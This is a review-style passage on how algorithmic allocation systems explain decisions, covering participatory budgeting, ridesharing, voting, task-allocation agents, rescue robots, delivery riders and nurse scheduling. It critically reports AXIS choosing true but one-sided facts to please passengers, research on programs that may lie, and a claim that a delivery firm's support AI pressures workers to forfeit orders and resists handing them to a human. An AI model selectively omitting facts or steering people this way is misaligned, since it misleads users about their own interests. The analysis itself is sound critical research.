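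In Winterthur, individual members controlled half of the money, about CHF 5,300 for each of the 36 who attended the final workshop. The other half went to eight shared aims that the committee had chosen and weighted, such as learning and support for newcomers. Small groups discussed which projects served each aim and gave those projects points. The algorithm funded a project only if its supporters had enough money left to pay for it, and split the cost among them according to their support.

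The program then produced "voting receipts", which listed how much each individual and each aim had contributed to a project. For example, a puppet theatre's bicycle tour of the city's neighbourhoods, which cost CHF 14,893, received points from 17 individuals and from the groups. It wouldn't have been funded with the points from either source alone.

Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part. In their comments, they differed much more on whether they understood the method. One hadn't quite understood it but was glad that "somehow everything was taken into account". Another was relieved that the calculation was so complex and believed this made the result just. Others wanted a better explanation of the software or found the final results hard to follow. The organisers had presented the results quickly at the end of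 a long day.

Yang and Scheurer conclude that most participants accepted the procedure as fair even when they didn't fully understand it. That fits the comments, but the published results include neither a comprehension test nor a count of participants who thought the procedure was fair. The satisfaction question was about taking part, which people can enjoy whatever the algorithm does. The paper acknowledges that Yang helped design the process and that Scheurer worked for the foundation that ran it.

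Trust of this kind can be reasonable. The members themselves had set the balance between individual votes and shared aims, and few people check the arithmetic of an election. But a person who is reassured by complexity would be just as reassured by a complicated but unfair method.

The committee members were also giving away a foundation's money, and the study didn't survey the people who lost out, the applicants behind the 78 unfunded proposals. A receipt shows who paid for a successful project, but a rejected applicant would need to know why nobody could pay for theirs and whether asking for less money would have helped.

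Poor understanding may have affected the allocation itself. One member reported that some people hadn't realised that small projects need fewer points than large ones, and so had sometimes distributed their points arbitrarily. A receipt can't correct that, because people receive it after they vote.

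## Choosing the reasons most likely to satisfy: shared rides and votes

A program that knows several true reasons for a decision can choose which ones to give. Kraus and colleagues proposed choosing those most likely to satisfy the listener. Two later experiments tried versions of this idea, one on shared taxi rides and one on votes.

### Comparing a shared ride with a taxi or a bus

Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021), in *Explaining Ridesharing*, built a program called AXIS (Automatic eXplainer for Increasing Satisfaction) for passengers who have just shared a taxi. In their test cases, an algorithm divided 12 people leaving the same New York station among taxis with up to four seats, so as to minimise the total distance driven. Passengers sharing a taxi split the fare in proportion to what a private taxi would have cost each of them.

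Zar and colleagues assume that passengers don't care who else went in which taxi, so AXIS doesn't explain how the 12 people were divided among the taxis. Instead, it compares the ride with a private taxi and with public transport. Neither is a foil, because neither is another way of dividing the 12 people among the taxis.

The researchers call AXIS a form of persuasive technology, meant to make people feel better about a ride they have already chosen so that they use the service more often.

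In one of their examples, a shared ride took 13 minutes and cost $7.53. Three programs described it to different participants:

| Program | What the passenger read |
|---|---|
| All known facts | A private taxi would have cost $13.83 and taken 12 minutes. Public transport costs $2.50 and would have taken 26 minutes. |
| Random selection | A taxi would have cost $6.30 more. Public transport would have saved only $5.03. |
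| AXIS | The ride saved $6.30 over a taxi. A taxi would have cost 83% more. The ride saved 4 minutes over public transport. |

AXIS left out that the taxi was a minute faster and that public transport cost a third as much. It also gave the taxi's price twice, once in dollars and once as a percentage. (The 4 minutes should be 13, since 26 − 13 = 13. This may be a slip in the write-up, because Zar and colleagues don't allow the program to give false information.)

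### How AXIS learned what to mention

Zar and colleagues started with 17 possible statements. Sixteen came from combining four choices: taxi or public transport, time or cost, an absolute or a percentage difference, and whether the statement was about the shared ride or the alternative. The last was about carbon dioxide emissions.

In the first experiment, 343 people imagined working for the ride service and picked the statements they thought would make a customer more satisfied. They mostly compared the ride with a taxi on cost and with public transport on time. Shared rides tend to be cheaper than taxis and faster than public transport. Participants also favoured the wording that gave the bigger percentage, such as "a taxi costs 25% more than the ride" over the equivalent "the ride costs 20% less than a taxi".

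The researchers kept six statements and asked another 180 people to choose among them for four rides each. They then trained a small neural network to predict these choices from the ride's cost and time, how those compared with the alternatives, and the emissions saved. On rides held back for testing, it correctly predicted whether people would pick a given statement 74.9% of the time. AXIS showed about 2.5 of the six statements on average, so if people picked about as many, always guessing "not picked" would have been right about 58% of the time.

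So AXIS learned what people believe will please a customer, and not from customers' own satisfaction ratings, as Kraus and colleagues had proposed.

### Why a rational program would tell everything

Zar and colleagues use the names "rational" agent and PBE agent for the program that gives all known facts. PBE stands for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a concept from game theory. Their dataset, *Satisfaction from shared rides* (2022), confirms that both names refer to this program.

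The argument is that even a program designed to please passengers has reason to mention a cheaper bus, because a rational passenger would notice the omission. Suppose she thinks a taxi might have cost $8, $10, $12 or $14, each equally likely, and knows that the program has the exact price. The program may withhold the price but may not lie about it, and it is designed to make her estimate as high as possible.

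If the program revealed only prices above the $11 average, she would infer from silence that the price was $8 or $10, and guess $9. The program would therefore do better to reveal a price of $10 too. Silence would then leave only $8 as a possibility. In general, the program gains by revealing every price except the lowest possible one, which she would infer from silence anyway.

In equilibrium, each side's plan is the best response to the other's, and the passenger's beliefs are consistent with the program's plan. The argument assumes that she knows what information the program has and what it is designed to achieve, and that she considers what it left out. Zar and colleagues expected that real people would not behave this way, and their experiments tested whether disclosing a well-chosen selection would work better than disclosing everything.

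### People preferred the selection

Participants read about two rides and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 156 people rated 312 rides that came with either AXIS's statements or all the facts. In another, 274 people rated 548 rides with either AXIS's statements or a random selection.

Satisfaction was significantly higher with AXIS than with all the facts (p < 0.00001) or the random selection (p < 0.001). The paper shows the average scores only in a bar chart, so the size of the difference is less clear.

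AXIS and the random program showed almost the same number of statements on average (2.55 and 2.51), so the number of statements can't explain that result. But the random program sometimes gave the passenger reasons to regret the ride, as in the example above, so a simple rule of mentioning only favourable comparisons might also have beaten it.

AXIS's explanations differed from full disclosure in two ways. They left out unwelcome facts, such as the $2.50 bus fare, and they calculated the savings, giving a saving of $6.30 instead of a taxi fare of $13.83. People may have liked the calculated savings just as much as the omissions. A version that gave all four comparisons as differences would have helped to separate the effects. The experiments also had no group that read no explanation, so they don't show that AXIS raises satisfaction. It might lower satisfaction, but by less than full disclosure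 does.

A follow-up paper, *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023), extended the theory to programs that can lie. Full disclosure is still the only equilibrium if the program must be honest or gains nothing from a lie. If the program is instead penalized for lying, there are two kinds of equilibrium. The program either tells the truth but sometimes has to stay silent, or gives false information. Some of the equilibria with false information seem unreasonable, and the paper proposes a criterion for ruling them out. These results concern rational passengers, so they don't explain why the people in the 2021 experiments were happier with less information.

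A more direct way to satisfy passengers is to give them better rides. Levinger, Hazon and Azaria took this approach in *Human satisfaction as the ultimate goal in ridesharing* (2020) by making satisfaction a goal of the assignment itself.

### A vote that leaves some people disappointed

In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) studied voting, which selects one winner for the whole group instead of dividing something among its members. The experiment is still relevant to allocations because some participants lose, and the program has to justify a result they didn't want.

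The vote was to choose the best of three cereal brands. Each participant played one of 29 voters and received a ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on which brand won. A second choice paid twice as much as a third choice, and a first choice paid four times as much. The winner was always the participant's second or third choice.

Participants saw a table of everyone's rankings and then the winner. They saw no rule for deciding the winner, because the researchers had picked the winners themselves instead of using one.

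### How the program found its reasons

Researchers who study voting have proposed many properties that a good winner should have. Suryanarayana and colleagues used six:

- the most first places
- the best Borda count, which gives more points for higher places
- the best Bucklin score, which adds second places to first places if no candidate has a majority of first places
- a win over each other candidate in a head-to-head comparison
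- the fewest last places
- the smallest number of voters who prefer any one rival

The program drops every property on which another candidate beats the winner. For each remaining property, it adds up the winner's leads over the other candidates and divides the total by the highest possible score, so it can compare properties measured on different scales. It then presents the properties with the highest results, up to three.

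One set of votes shows the effect of this selection. The brands are labelled A, B and C here, and the figures are calculated from the published vote counts.

| Brand | First places | First or second places | Last places | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 13 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 21 | 8 | 2 |

The researchers used these votes with C as the winner for some participants and B for others. When C won, the program cited its head-to-head wins, its 21 first or second places and its small number of last places. When B won, the only reason left was that B had the most first places. The program didn't mention that B also had the most last places, or that 15 of the 29 voters preferred C to B.

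Each list is true, and a reader who saw only one could easily think the result was obvious. The experiment tested what Suryanarayana and colleagues, in their survey of the field, call justifications, which defend a decision by appealing to accepted norms. They distinguish these from explanations, which give the system's reasons for the decision.

The researchers compared these reasons with reasons written by people. For each of six combinations of votes and winner, 15 online workers wrote three reasons in support of the winner, and 20 others picked the three most convincing. The experiment used the three picked most often. Some of these repeated each other, and some cited a property on which the winner wasn't the best candidate. Including these 210 workers, the project had 675 participants.

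### What changed for the losers

The other 465 participants read the program's reasons (154 people), the crowd's reasons (153) or no reasons (158). They then rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the outcome and whether the winner was "rightfully elected". Suryanarayana and colleagues call the second rating "acceptance". It measures agreement with the decision, but participants had no chance to contest the result or otherwise act on it.

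Both kinds of explanation significantly raised average satisfaction and acceptance (p < 0.05). The increases were 13% to 22% of the gap between the average without explanations and a perfect score of 5. For example, an average of 3 would rise by 0.26 to 0.44 points.

The gains were significantly larger for people whose third choice had won than for those whose second choice had. This is encouraging because the most disappointed people most need an explanation. However, they probably also started lower and had more room to rise.

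The program's reasons worked about as well as the crowd's on both ratings and better on a third measure. When participants could name a different brand that they thought should have won, significantly fewer named one after reading the program's reasons than after reading the crowd's reasons or no reasons.

Explanations helped most when the winner did not have the most first places but was best on the other five properties. When the winner's only advantage was having the most first places, explanations didn't improve satisfaction and improved acceptance only slightly. Counting first places is the most familiar way to decide a vote, so participants who saw the first kind of result may have thought the wrong brand had won until they read about the other properties. If so, the explanations improved their understanding, but the study didn't test this.

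The study had no placebo explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any list of reasons. Suryanarayana and colleagues argue against this because the program's reasons did better with some results and the crowd's with others. But the 465 people were split across six results and three conditions, so each average comes from only about 26 people, and some of that variation could be chance.

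To screen out careless answers, the researchers also excluded anyone who said they were satisfied that their first choice had lost. Participants answered that question after reading the explanation, so this could have removed people whom the explanation had reconciled to losing.

### Helpful brevity or manipulation?

One good argument for leaving causes out of an explanation is that people do this when they explain things to each other. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people rarely list every cause of an event, because there are often too many to follow. Instead, they tend to pick causes that are relevant, unusual or possible to change.

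Lai and colleagues then tested selective explanations in two experiments, with 118 and 161 people, who used an AI's advice to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Emphasising the words that people would consider relevant raised participants' perceived understanding, and there was evidence that it made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. So a shorter explanation can help people judge a system, at least when it keeps what they would consider relevant.

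A complete explanation can also obscure what a person needs to know. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), a rejected applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features behind the decision, when $200 more income would have been enough to get accepted. Similarly, a ride-sharing passenger who would never take a bus might not need to know the bus fare. Her ride is already over, so telling her about the money she saved does her no obvious harm.

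AXIS doesn't select for relevance, which weakens this defence. The bus fare is as useful as the taxi fare to a passenger who wants to know whether she paid a fair price. But AXIS learned from statements that people chose to please a customer, so it learned to mention the comparisons that make the ride look good.

*Lying and deception in games*, a 2020 economics paper, counts even a true message as deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. If the passenger assumes that the bus costs about the same as her ride, AXIS's explanation is deceptive in this sense, because the full list of facts would have corrected her. The definition is strict enough to cover omissions that nobody would mind. But the passenger would have reason to mind this one, because Zar and colleagues want her to share rides more often, and on a trip like the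 one in the example, her mistake would cost her $5.03 each time.

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use AI, calls for explanations that are "truthful and meaningful". AXIS's explanations are truthful, but whether they are meaningful depends on what the passenger wants to know.

More recent evidence suggests that giving people explanations they like can also lead them to make worse decisions. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 60 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. An AI suggested turns, about 30% of them wrong, and explained each suggestion with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. Participants could spot a wrong suggestion from flaws in its explanation.

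One version of the program chose the format each person seemed to like best. Another also considered which format helped that person avoid mistakes. People gave the first version more positive feedback during the task (p = 0.02), but they accepted more of its wrong suggestions (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). Each participant tried only two of the five versions, so each comparison used a fraction of the 60 people. The program also varied only the format, not the facts. Even so, the result suggests that approval should not be the only target, because pursuing it alone can make people rely on the program less appropriately.

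This method of selecting reasons is easier to defend in the voting study than in the ridesharing study, because the voters could find what the program left out. They had the full table of rankings in front of them, so anyone who doubted that B should have won could count the last places. AXIS's passengers had no such table, and most people don't know what every trip would have cost by taxi or bus.

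A voting program could also meet a stricter standard by justifying the result with a set of principles that rules out every other possible winner, as in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022). A consistent set of principles can't justify both B and C this way. Different sets might still support different winners, but the disappointed voter could then see which principle she was being asked to accept. However, such justifications take a lot of computation to find and may be harder to read than "B had the most first places".

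Selective disclosure may also stop working once people recognise it. A passenger who notices that her app never mentions the bus can start to assume that the omitted comparison is unfavourable, as the rational passenger does. Kraus and colleagues had advised designers to consider long-term satisfaction, but participants in the ridesharing study rated only two imaginary rides, too few to learn what the program tends to omit.

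### Neither study tested comprehension

The ridesharing study had an attention check on general facts, such as whether a shared ride may take longer than a private one. Participants in the voting study took a quiz on a sample table before the main task. Neither study included a question about the explanations themselves.

Asking participants in the ridesharing study "What was the cheapest way to make this trip?" would have tested their comprehension. Those who read all the facts could have answered, while those who read AXIS's statements in the example would have had to guess. The AXIS group, though more satisfied, would probably have understood less.

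The voting study could have asked which brand would win if only B and C were running. Participants could have worked out the answer from the table. When C won, the program's reasons also gave them the answer, but when B won, the program's only reason suggested the wrong brand.

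## Explanations to people who then do the assigned work

Once Mira starts counting stock, she can check the program's explanation. If it gave her the job because she counts quickly, and she is still in the stockroom at closing time, she has reason to doubt the explanation. A student imagining a restaurant kitchen can't check an explanation this way. The explanation may also change how Mira works, and therefore how long the count takes. Experiments can measure these effects only if participants do the work.

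### Praise, criticism or no reason

Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen (2023), in *Relative Effects of Positive and Negative Explanations on Satisfaction and Performance*, paired a software agent with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of several rounds, the agent divided a set of tasks of different types between itself and its human partner. Neither partner knew at first what the other was good at, so the agent adapted its allocations from round to round to improve the team's performance.

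The researchers compared positive explanations, negative explanations and no explanation. A positive explanation justifies an allocation by what the worker does well, and a negative one by what the worker does badly. *Effects of Explanation Types on User Satisfaction and Performance in Human-agent Teams* (Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen, 2024), a longer version of the work, calls these strength-based and weakness-based explanations.

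Mira counts stock faster than Jonas (4 hours against 7) but writes reports more slowly (3 hours against 2). The program could therefore truthfully give her either kind of explanation for being assigned the stock count, that she counts faster or that she writes more slowly.

The second version might hurt more, and it would also mislead her into thinking she could get her Saturdays back by writing faster. She is weak at reports, but that doesn't affect the decision. Even if she could finish the report instantly, the swap would take 7 hours, because Jonas needs that long for the count, and the current plan takes 6.

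Lavender and colleagues measured people's performance and surveyed them on satisfaction, motivation, trust in the agent, and how understandable and explanatory they found the explanations. In the 2024 version, they ask whether explanations improve satisfaction and performance, and which of the other ratings are associated with those two outcomes. The abstracts of the two papers include these questions but not the answers. The design also raises some problems that studies with imaginary tasks don't have.

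An explanation that tells workers how well they performed also gives them feedback. Abuhaimed, Karaoglu and Sen (2023) point out in *Choosing the Task Allocator*, a companion experiment on the same kind of team, that people often can't estimate their own competence accurately. Someone who learns that they are bad at one type of task might take more care with it, or stop trying. If workers who got explanations did better than those who didn't, the cause could be the reason for the allocation or just the feedback. A group that saw its scores but got no reasons would help separate the two.

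The agent also learns from the work that its explanations influence. Suppose it tells a worker after one unlucky round that they are weak at a task, and the discouraged worker does that task carelessly in the next round. The agent now has more evidence of weakness and may take over those tasks. Its explanation has become true, but the team's total score might barely fall, so researchers would need to look at the worker's own results to notice the harm.

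Correlations between the ratings and performance are hard to interpret for a similar reason: people who do well may be pleased with everything, including the explanations. Good performers were also more satisfied in the later pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues. That study, which Sen also worked on, criticises the field's heavy reliance on satisfaction surveys. Performance is also limited evidence of understanding, because a worker can do a task very well without knowing why the agent assigned it to them.

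### Sharing a rescue with a robot

Students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tested explanations in rescue games, where a person and a simulated robot divide the work and then carry it out. In a master's thesis, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) had 42 people clear obstacles and bring victims to safety with a robot partner. The robot couldn't move a tree alone. It could move a large rock in 15 seconds, or in 5 with the player's help. It therefore suggested working together if the player was free and less than 10 seconds away, but the player could refuse.

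Each player played once with short messages and once with longer ones, in random order. The short messages had two parts, what the robot had found and what it suggested. The longer ones also covered whether the robot could do the job alone and what it would do next. For jobs like moving the rock, they had a fifth part, how many seconds teamwork would save or waste. For example, if a player was 4 seconds away, moving the rock together would take 9 seconds instead of 15, saving 6.

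Zhou decided against contrastive explanations because the robot was unlikely to know what alternative each player had in mind. But the longer message about the rock is close to contrastive, because it compares working together with leaving the rock to the robot, which is probably the alternative that any player who is busy elsewhere has in mind.

The longer messages made no significant difference to the team's score, the player's workload, trust in the robot or satisfaction with the explanations (p-values from 0.24 to 0.98). Zhou had expected experienced gamers to benefit from more information and beginners from less, but found no significant evidence of this, though the result for trust came closest (p = 0.08). With 12 experts, 16 intermediate players and 14 beginners, the experiment could only have detected a fairly strong pattern.

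The extra information was also of little use. Players had already learned the rules and abilities in a tutorial, so they learned nothing from a reminder that the robot couldn't lift a tree. The time saved was new information, but it was small, at most 10 seconds for a large rock. Players who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations, perhaps because busy people had no patience for messages or because annoying messages made the game feel like harder work.

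### General rules and particular reasons

In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) asked whether people prefer to hear the general rules behind an allocation. The 40 participants supervised a firefighting robot in a burning office building. The robot allocated the right to decide, for instance, whether it was too dangerous to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim.

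The robot used features such as the temperature and the number of victims to estimate how morally sensitive each decision was. It kept the decision if the estimate was below a threshold and passed it to the participant if it was above. Participants could take a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

Half of the participants got a baseline explanation of how each feature had contributed to the estimate in that case, often with a chart. The other half got the estimate and a general rule, such as how often decisions of this kind fall below the threshold when no people are involved. Researchers call the first kind local and the second global.

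Pandeva found no significant difference in trust in the robot's ability (p = 0.42), trust in its morals (p = 0.32) or satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.50). Participants also took decisions away from the robot about equally often (p = 0.33). This last measure tests acceptance better than the measures in most studies of allocation, because it records what people did when they disagreed.

The thesis concludes that the two kinds of explanation are comparably effective, but twenty people per group is too few to establish that. The baseline was itself a detailed explanation, so the comparison also can't show whether general rules are better than no explanation.

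Some of the rules were also poor explanations. In one sample message, the robot passes a decision to the participant because the estimate is above the threshold, then adds that this happens in 30.77% of cases when the temperature is high and the victim is far from the source of the fire. By that rule, the robot would usually have kept the decision. In the matching rule for victims close to the fire, the estimate is below the threshold in 76.92% of cases, compared with about 69% for distant victims, so distance hardly mattered.

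Pandeva calculated these percentages by trying every possible combination of the input values, including combinations that might almost never occur, so they don't reflect how often each combination comes up in fires. They would have been little help to a participant who wanted to predict who would get the next decision. The thesis doesn't report asking anyone to make that prediction.

In a larger experiment with a similar firefighting game, the content of an explanation did change people's behavior. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, divided 72 participants into three groups. Everyone worked with two robots, one of which kept more decisions for itself. When a robot allocated a decision, one group learned which features had contributed to the allocation, another learned the decision's potential consequences, and the third got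 no additional information.

People who learned the potential consequences disagreed with the robot more and took more decisions back, especially in more morally sensitive situations. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that this explanation would reduce agreement with the more independent robot. Participants also agreed more with the robot that left more decisions to them, and had more moral trust in it.

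Verhagen and colleagues consider the explanation of consequences useful, even though it made people less likely to accept the robot's decisions, because they want people to notice what is at stake and take responsibility for it. It may have had more effect than the list of features because it described what might happen to the victims rather than how the robot made its calculation. However, more overrides improve appropriate reliance only if people take back the decisions that the robot would have got wrong.

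These participants could also act on a disagreement by clicking a button, which gave them more responsibility. Mira, by contrast, wants less work and has no such button.

### Delivery riders and their algorithmic boss

None of the players depended on a robot for their income. *Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) tested explanations on 1,107 gig workers, who are paid by the job. All of them worked for a major food-delivery platform in China, according to *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' summary of the article for the Journal of Management Studies. Like nurses who live with a shift plan, they knew the kind of decision they were judging.

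The experiment compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, which give the factors behind an outcome. It also compared local explanations with global ones. Four invented messages about a late delivery show how the types combine:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "You got a penalty because this order was 12 minutes late." | "The system gives penalties for late orders." |
| Counterfactual | "If you had arrived 12 minutes earlier, you would have had no penalty." | "Riders who arrive on time get no penalty." |

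Workers accepted the AI's decisions more readily when the explanations were counterfactual rather than factual, or local rather than global. But combining local and counterfactual explanations weakened these benefits. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mental overload. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario gave similar results.

A weaker benefit could mean that a second improvement to the message raises acceptance by less than it would alone, or that it lowers acceptance. Suppose acceptance averaged 4.0 with a global factual message and 4.5 with one that was either local or counterfactual. If the two improvements added up, a message with both would score 5.0. A score of 4.7 would mean that each improvement did less in combination, but the combined message would still be the best of the four. A score of 4.2 would make it worse than either improvement alone. The article's abstract fits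 both cases. *TMI AI* (2026), an account from Macquarie University, where two of the researchers work, makes the stronger claim that acceptance drops when workers get both.

The researchers illustrate overload with an example that doesn't match the combination they tested. In the summary, a rider called Alex reads that his rating fell because, among other things, his "latency in the downtown zone" had risen by 15% relative to the global average. This is a local factual explanation full of jargon. In the version they recommend, Alex reads that he should accept the next two orders within 30 seconds to improve his rating. That version covers what he could change in his own case, which is closer to the combination that supposedly overwhelms people. Plain wording may matter at least as much as the type of explanation.

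The results also may not apply well to allocation. The summary mentions that algorithms assign work to riders, but its worked example is about a rating. The university's examples are late deliveries and penalties. Information Age, an Australian publication that interviewed Yang in 2026, adds the example of a rider who could have arrived on time by taking another route. In all of these cases, the rider can do better next time without anyone else losing out.

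Counterfactual explanations may be less useful to a rider who asks why a colleague got a well-paid order. If the colleague was nearer the restaurant, a valid counterfactual explanation would be "You would have got it if you had been 300 metres closer." But the rider couldn't have known where to wait, and if every rider followed the advice, they would all wait at the same restaurant. The benefit of counterfactual explanations in this study may therefore come from the kind of decision it described.

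The participants were actual riders, but the decisions they responded to were apparently hypothetical. Yang and colleagues call the study a scenario-based experiment, which normally means that participants read about a situation and report how they would respond. Riders have more time to think when answering a survey than when riding in traffic, so long explanations might cause more trouble at work than they did in the study.

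The article also reports that acceptance mediated the link between explanations and workers' relations with management, which suggests that explanations improved those relations by making decisions more acceptable. The experiment varied the explanations but couldn't assign people to accept or reject a decision, so part of the link between acceptance and relations could run the other way. Riders who already think well of the platform may be more willing to accept its decisions.

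Higher acceptance isn't always in a rider's interest. Alexi Edwards, a gig worker and the food-delivery delegate of Australia's Transport Workers' Union, told Information Age that when DoorDash workers contact the company's support AI, it tries to get them to give up the order without pay in return for an unaffected completion rate. Edwards said it also resists requests to speak to a human. A worker who agrees to give up the order has accepted a change to the allocation, so a study that measured only acceptance would count the conversation as a success. DoorDash did not respond to Information Age's request for comment by its deadline.

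## Nurses and ward managers judging AI changes to a shift plan

In a hospital, one person often reads a scheduling program's reasons and another works the shift. For example, a ward manager may accept a suggestion that takes away a nurse's free Saturday. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such suggestions on 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses, who work to them.

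The study used a within-subjects design, and participants thought aloud and wore glasses that tracked their eye movements.

### Where the suggestions and reasons came from

For each shift over the next 30 days, the program forecasts how much care the patients will need and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent. It counts one nurse for every 480 minutes of care in a shift.

A separate part of the program suggests improvements to the existing plan. Rollwagen and colleagues call these suggestions AI advice, although they come from fixed rules. The program gives the plan a penalty for every shift with too many or too few nurses and for every broken regulation, such as more than five working days in a row. It then searches for changes to a single nurse's shift that lower the penalty. Under each suggestion, it prints a few words naming the part of the penalty that the change reduces most.

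Suppose an early shift has six nurses and the late shift has four, but each needs five. If the penalty is one point for each nurse too many or too few, moving Nina Reuter from early to late lowers it from 2 to 0. Nina is one of 22 invented nurses in the study's plan, and the reason given under the suggestion for her was "reduction of overstaffing, reduction of understaffing".

The printed reason explains to a ward manager why the change is better than leaving the plan alone. Nina would probably want to know why she was moved instead of one of the other five early nurses. Moving one of them would lower the penalty just as much, unless it broke a rule, so the printed reason doesn't explain why the program picked her. The penalty also didn't account for what she wanted.

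### A comprehension test, but on the forecasts

Before seeing any advice, participants answered questions about the forecasts for the late shift from 10 to 20 March. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a lighter band around the line to show the range of likely values, so a wide band meant an uncertain forecast. The last version also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. The researchers made the bands by hand to suit the questions.

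They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss a correct day or name a wrong one. Someone who named the only correct day and one wrong day would score 0.67.

| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is the need for care lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
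| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants did badly on both questions about uncertainty. The score of 0.28 would fit four correct answers, one half-correct answer and eleven wrong ones. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the uncertainty band when they should have looked at its width. One picked a day "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there".

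An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that this brief explanation wasn't enough, and the scores support them. But both versions with a band had the button, so the study can't show whether the explanation helped a little or not at all.

The high scores in the first row are weaker evidence of comprehension than they look. The program displayed an overview of the days that needed action, so participants could answer the question in that row without understanding the forecasts the overview was based on.

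Showing past results seemed to help participants with one question. Going by the published averages, the number who found the day with the most uncertain absence forecast rose from 7 to 12. This was the only significant difference between versions in the test. However, participants also named many wrong days, and they always saw the version with past results last, so they had also had more practice.

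Adding the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale (p = .006), which Rollwagen and colleagues treat as a drawback. Most people misread the band, so the drop more likely came from confusion than from understanding that a forecast might be wrong, which would have justified some loss of confidence. Confidence was not significantly related to how well people answered (p = .23), so a planner who feels sure of a forecast may still have misread it.

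This test covered only the forecasts. Nobody had to show that they understood a reason for a suggestion, for example by saying which shift would be short of staff if they declined it.

### The reasons barely changed what people accepted

In the second half of the study, participants saw six suggestions with reasons and six without, in random order, and accepted or declined each one.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
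|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Trust in the program | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Explainability score | 5.25 | 5.28 |

On average, participants accepted 71 out of 96 suggestions without reasons and 72 out of 96 with them (p = .729). Confidence didn't differ significantly either (p = .890).

This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the study had only 16 people. If giving reasons had led people to accept half a suggestion more on average, raising acceptance from 74% to 82%, the study would probably have missed it. A large effect is much less likely, at least with the reasons and planners in this study.

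The number of accepted suggestions is also weak evidence about appropriate reliance, because the researchers didn't sort the suggestions into good and bad ones. Reasons might have helped people reject a poor suggestion and accept a better one without changing the total.

More confident participants accepted fewer suggestions (p = .023). Perhaps people who know how to plan a ward trust their own plan more than a program's changes to it. If so, making planners feel more confident won't necessarily lead them to accept more of the program's changes.

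The explainability score, which comes from a questionnaire about how well a system explains itself, was practically the same whether or not the program gave reasons for its advice. Participants may have been rating the program as a whole, including its tutorial and highlighted shifts. A researcher could have learned almost nothing about the reasons from this score alone.

People were much more positive in the interviews. Eleven found the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. They liked knowing why the program suggested a change, especially when the reason fitted what they knew about running a ward. Of 49 remarks about explanations, 32 were positive and four negative. These counts are approximate because the researchers' independent coding of the interviews didn't meet their own standard for agreement, and they had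 to settle their differences in a joint session.

A few participants found the text too long, and some hadn't noticed the reasons at all. One thought the reasons would be most useful to people with less planning experience. That might help explain why acceptance hardly changed, since 12 of the 16 participants planned shifts as part of their job. An experienced manager can often see that a shift is overstaffed without reading the reason under the suggestion.

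Participants also wanted a person to check the program's work. Eight supported using AI in their planning if it could consider individual wishes and fairness, which the tested program didn't do.

### What eye tracking can show about engagement

In most studies of explanations, researchers can only ask people whether they read one. Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, so it can show that an explanation drew attention, but not that anyone understood it.

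With reasons on the screen, the typical share of viewing time that people spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were significant. Average viewing times across the advice, the plan and the list of broken rules give a more concrete picture:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, including any reasons | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
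| List of broken rules | 11 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Shift plan | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |

The total was about 162 seconds in both cases, so people seem to have spent less time on the plan instead of taking longer overall. (The evidence for the shift is in the shares. Rollwagen and colleagues found no reliable change in the absolute times.)

They interpret this as a sign that people relied on the reasons instead of checking for themselves. Because acceptance didn't change, they think people used the reasons as a "reassurance cue" without evaluating them as evidence, much as people can respond to placebo explanations.

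The fall in time spent on the plan fits this interpretation, but the other results give it little support. If the reasons had reassured people, they would probably have accepted more suggestions, felt more confident or trusted the program more, but none of these changed noticeably. The study also had no placebo explanation, so it can't show whether an empty reason would have moved people's gaze just as much.

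Participants may have spent longer on the advice simply because there was more to read. Fourteen seconds spread over six reasons is a little over two seconds each, about the time it takes to read a few words.

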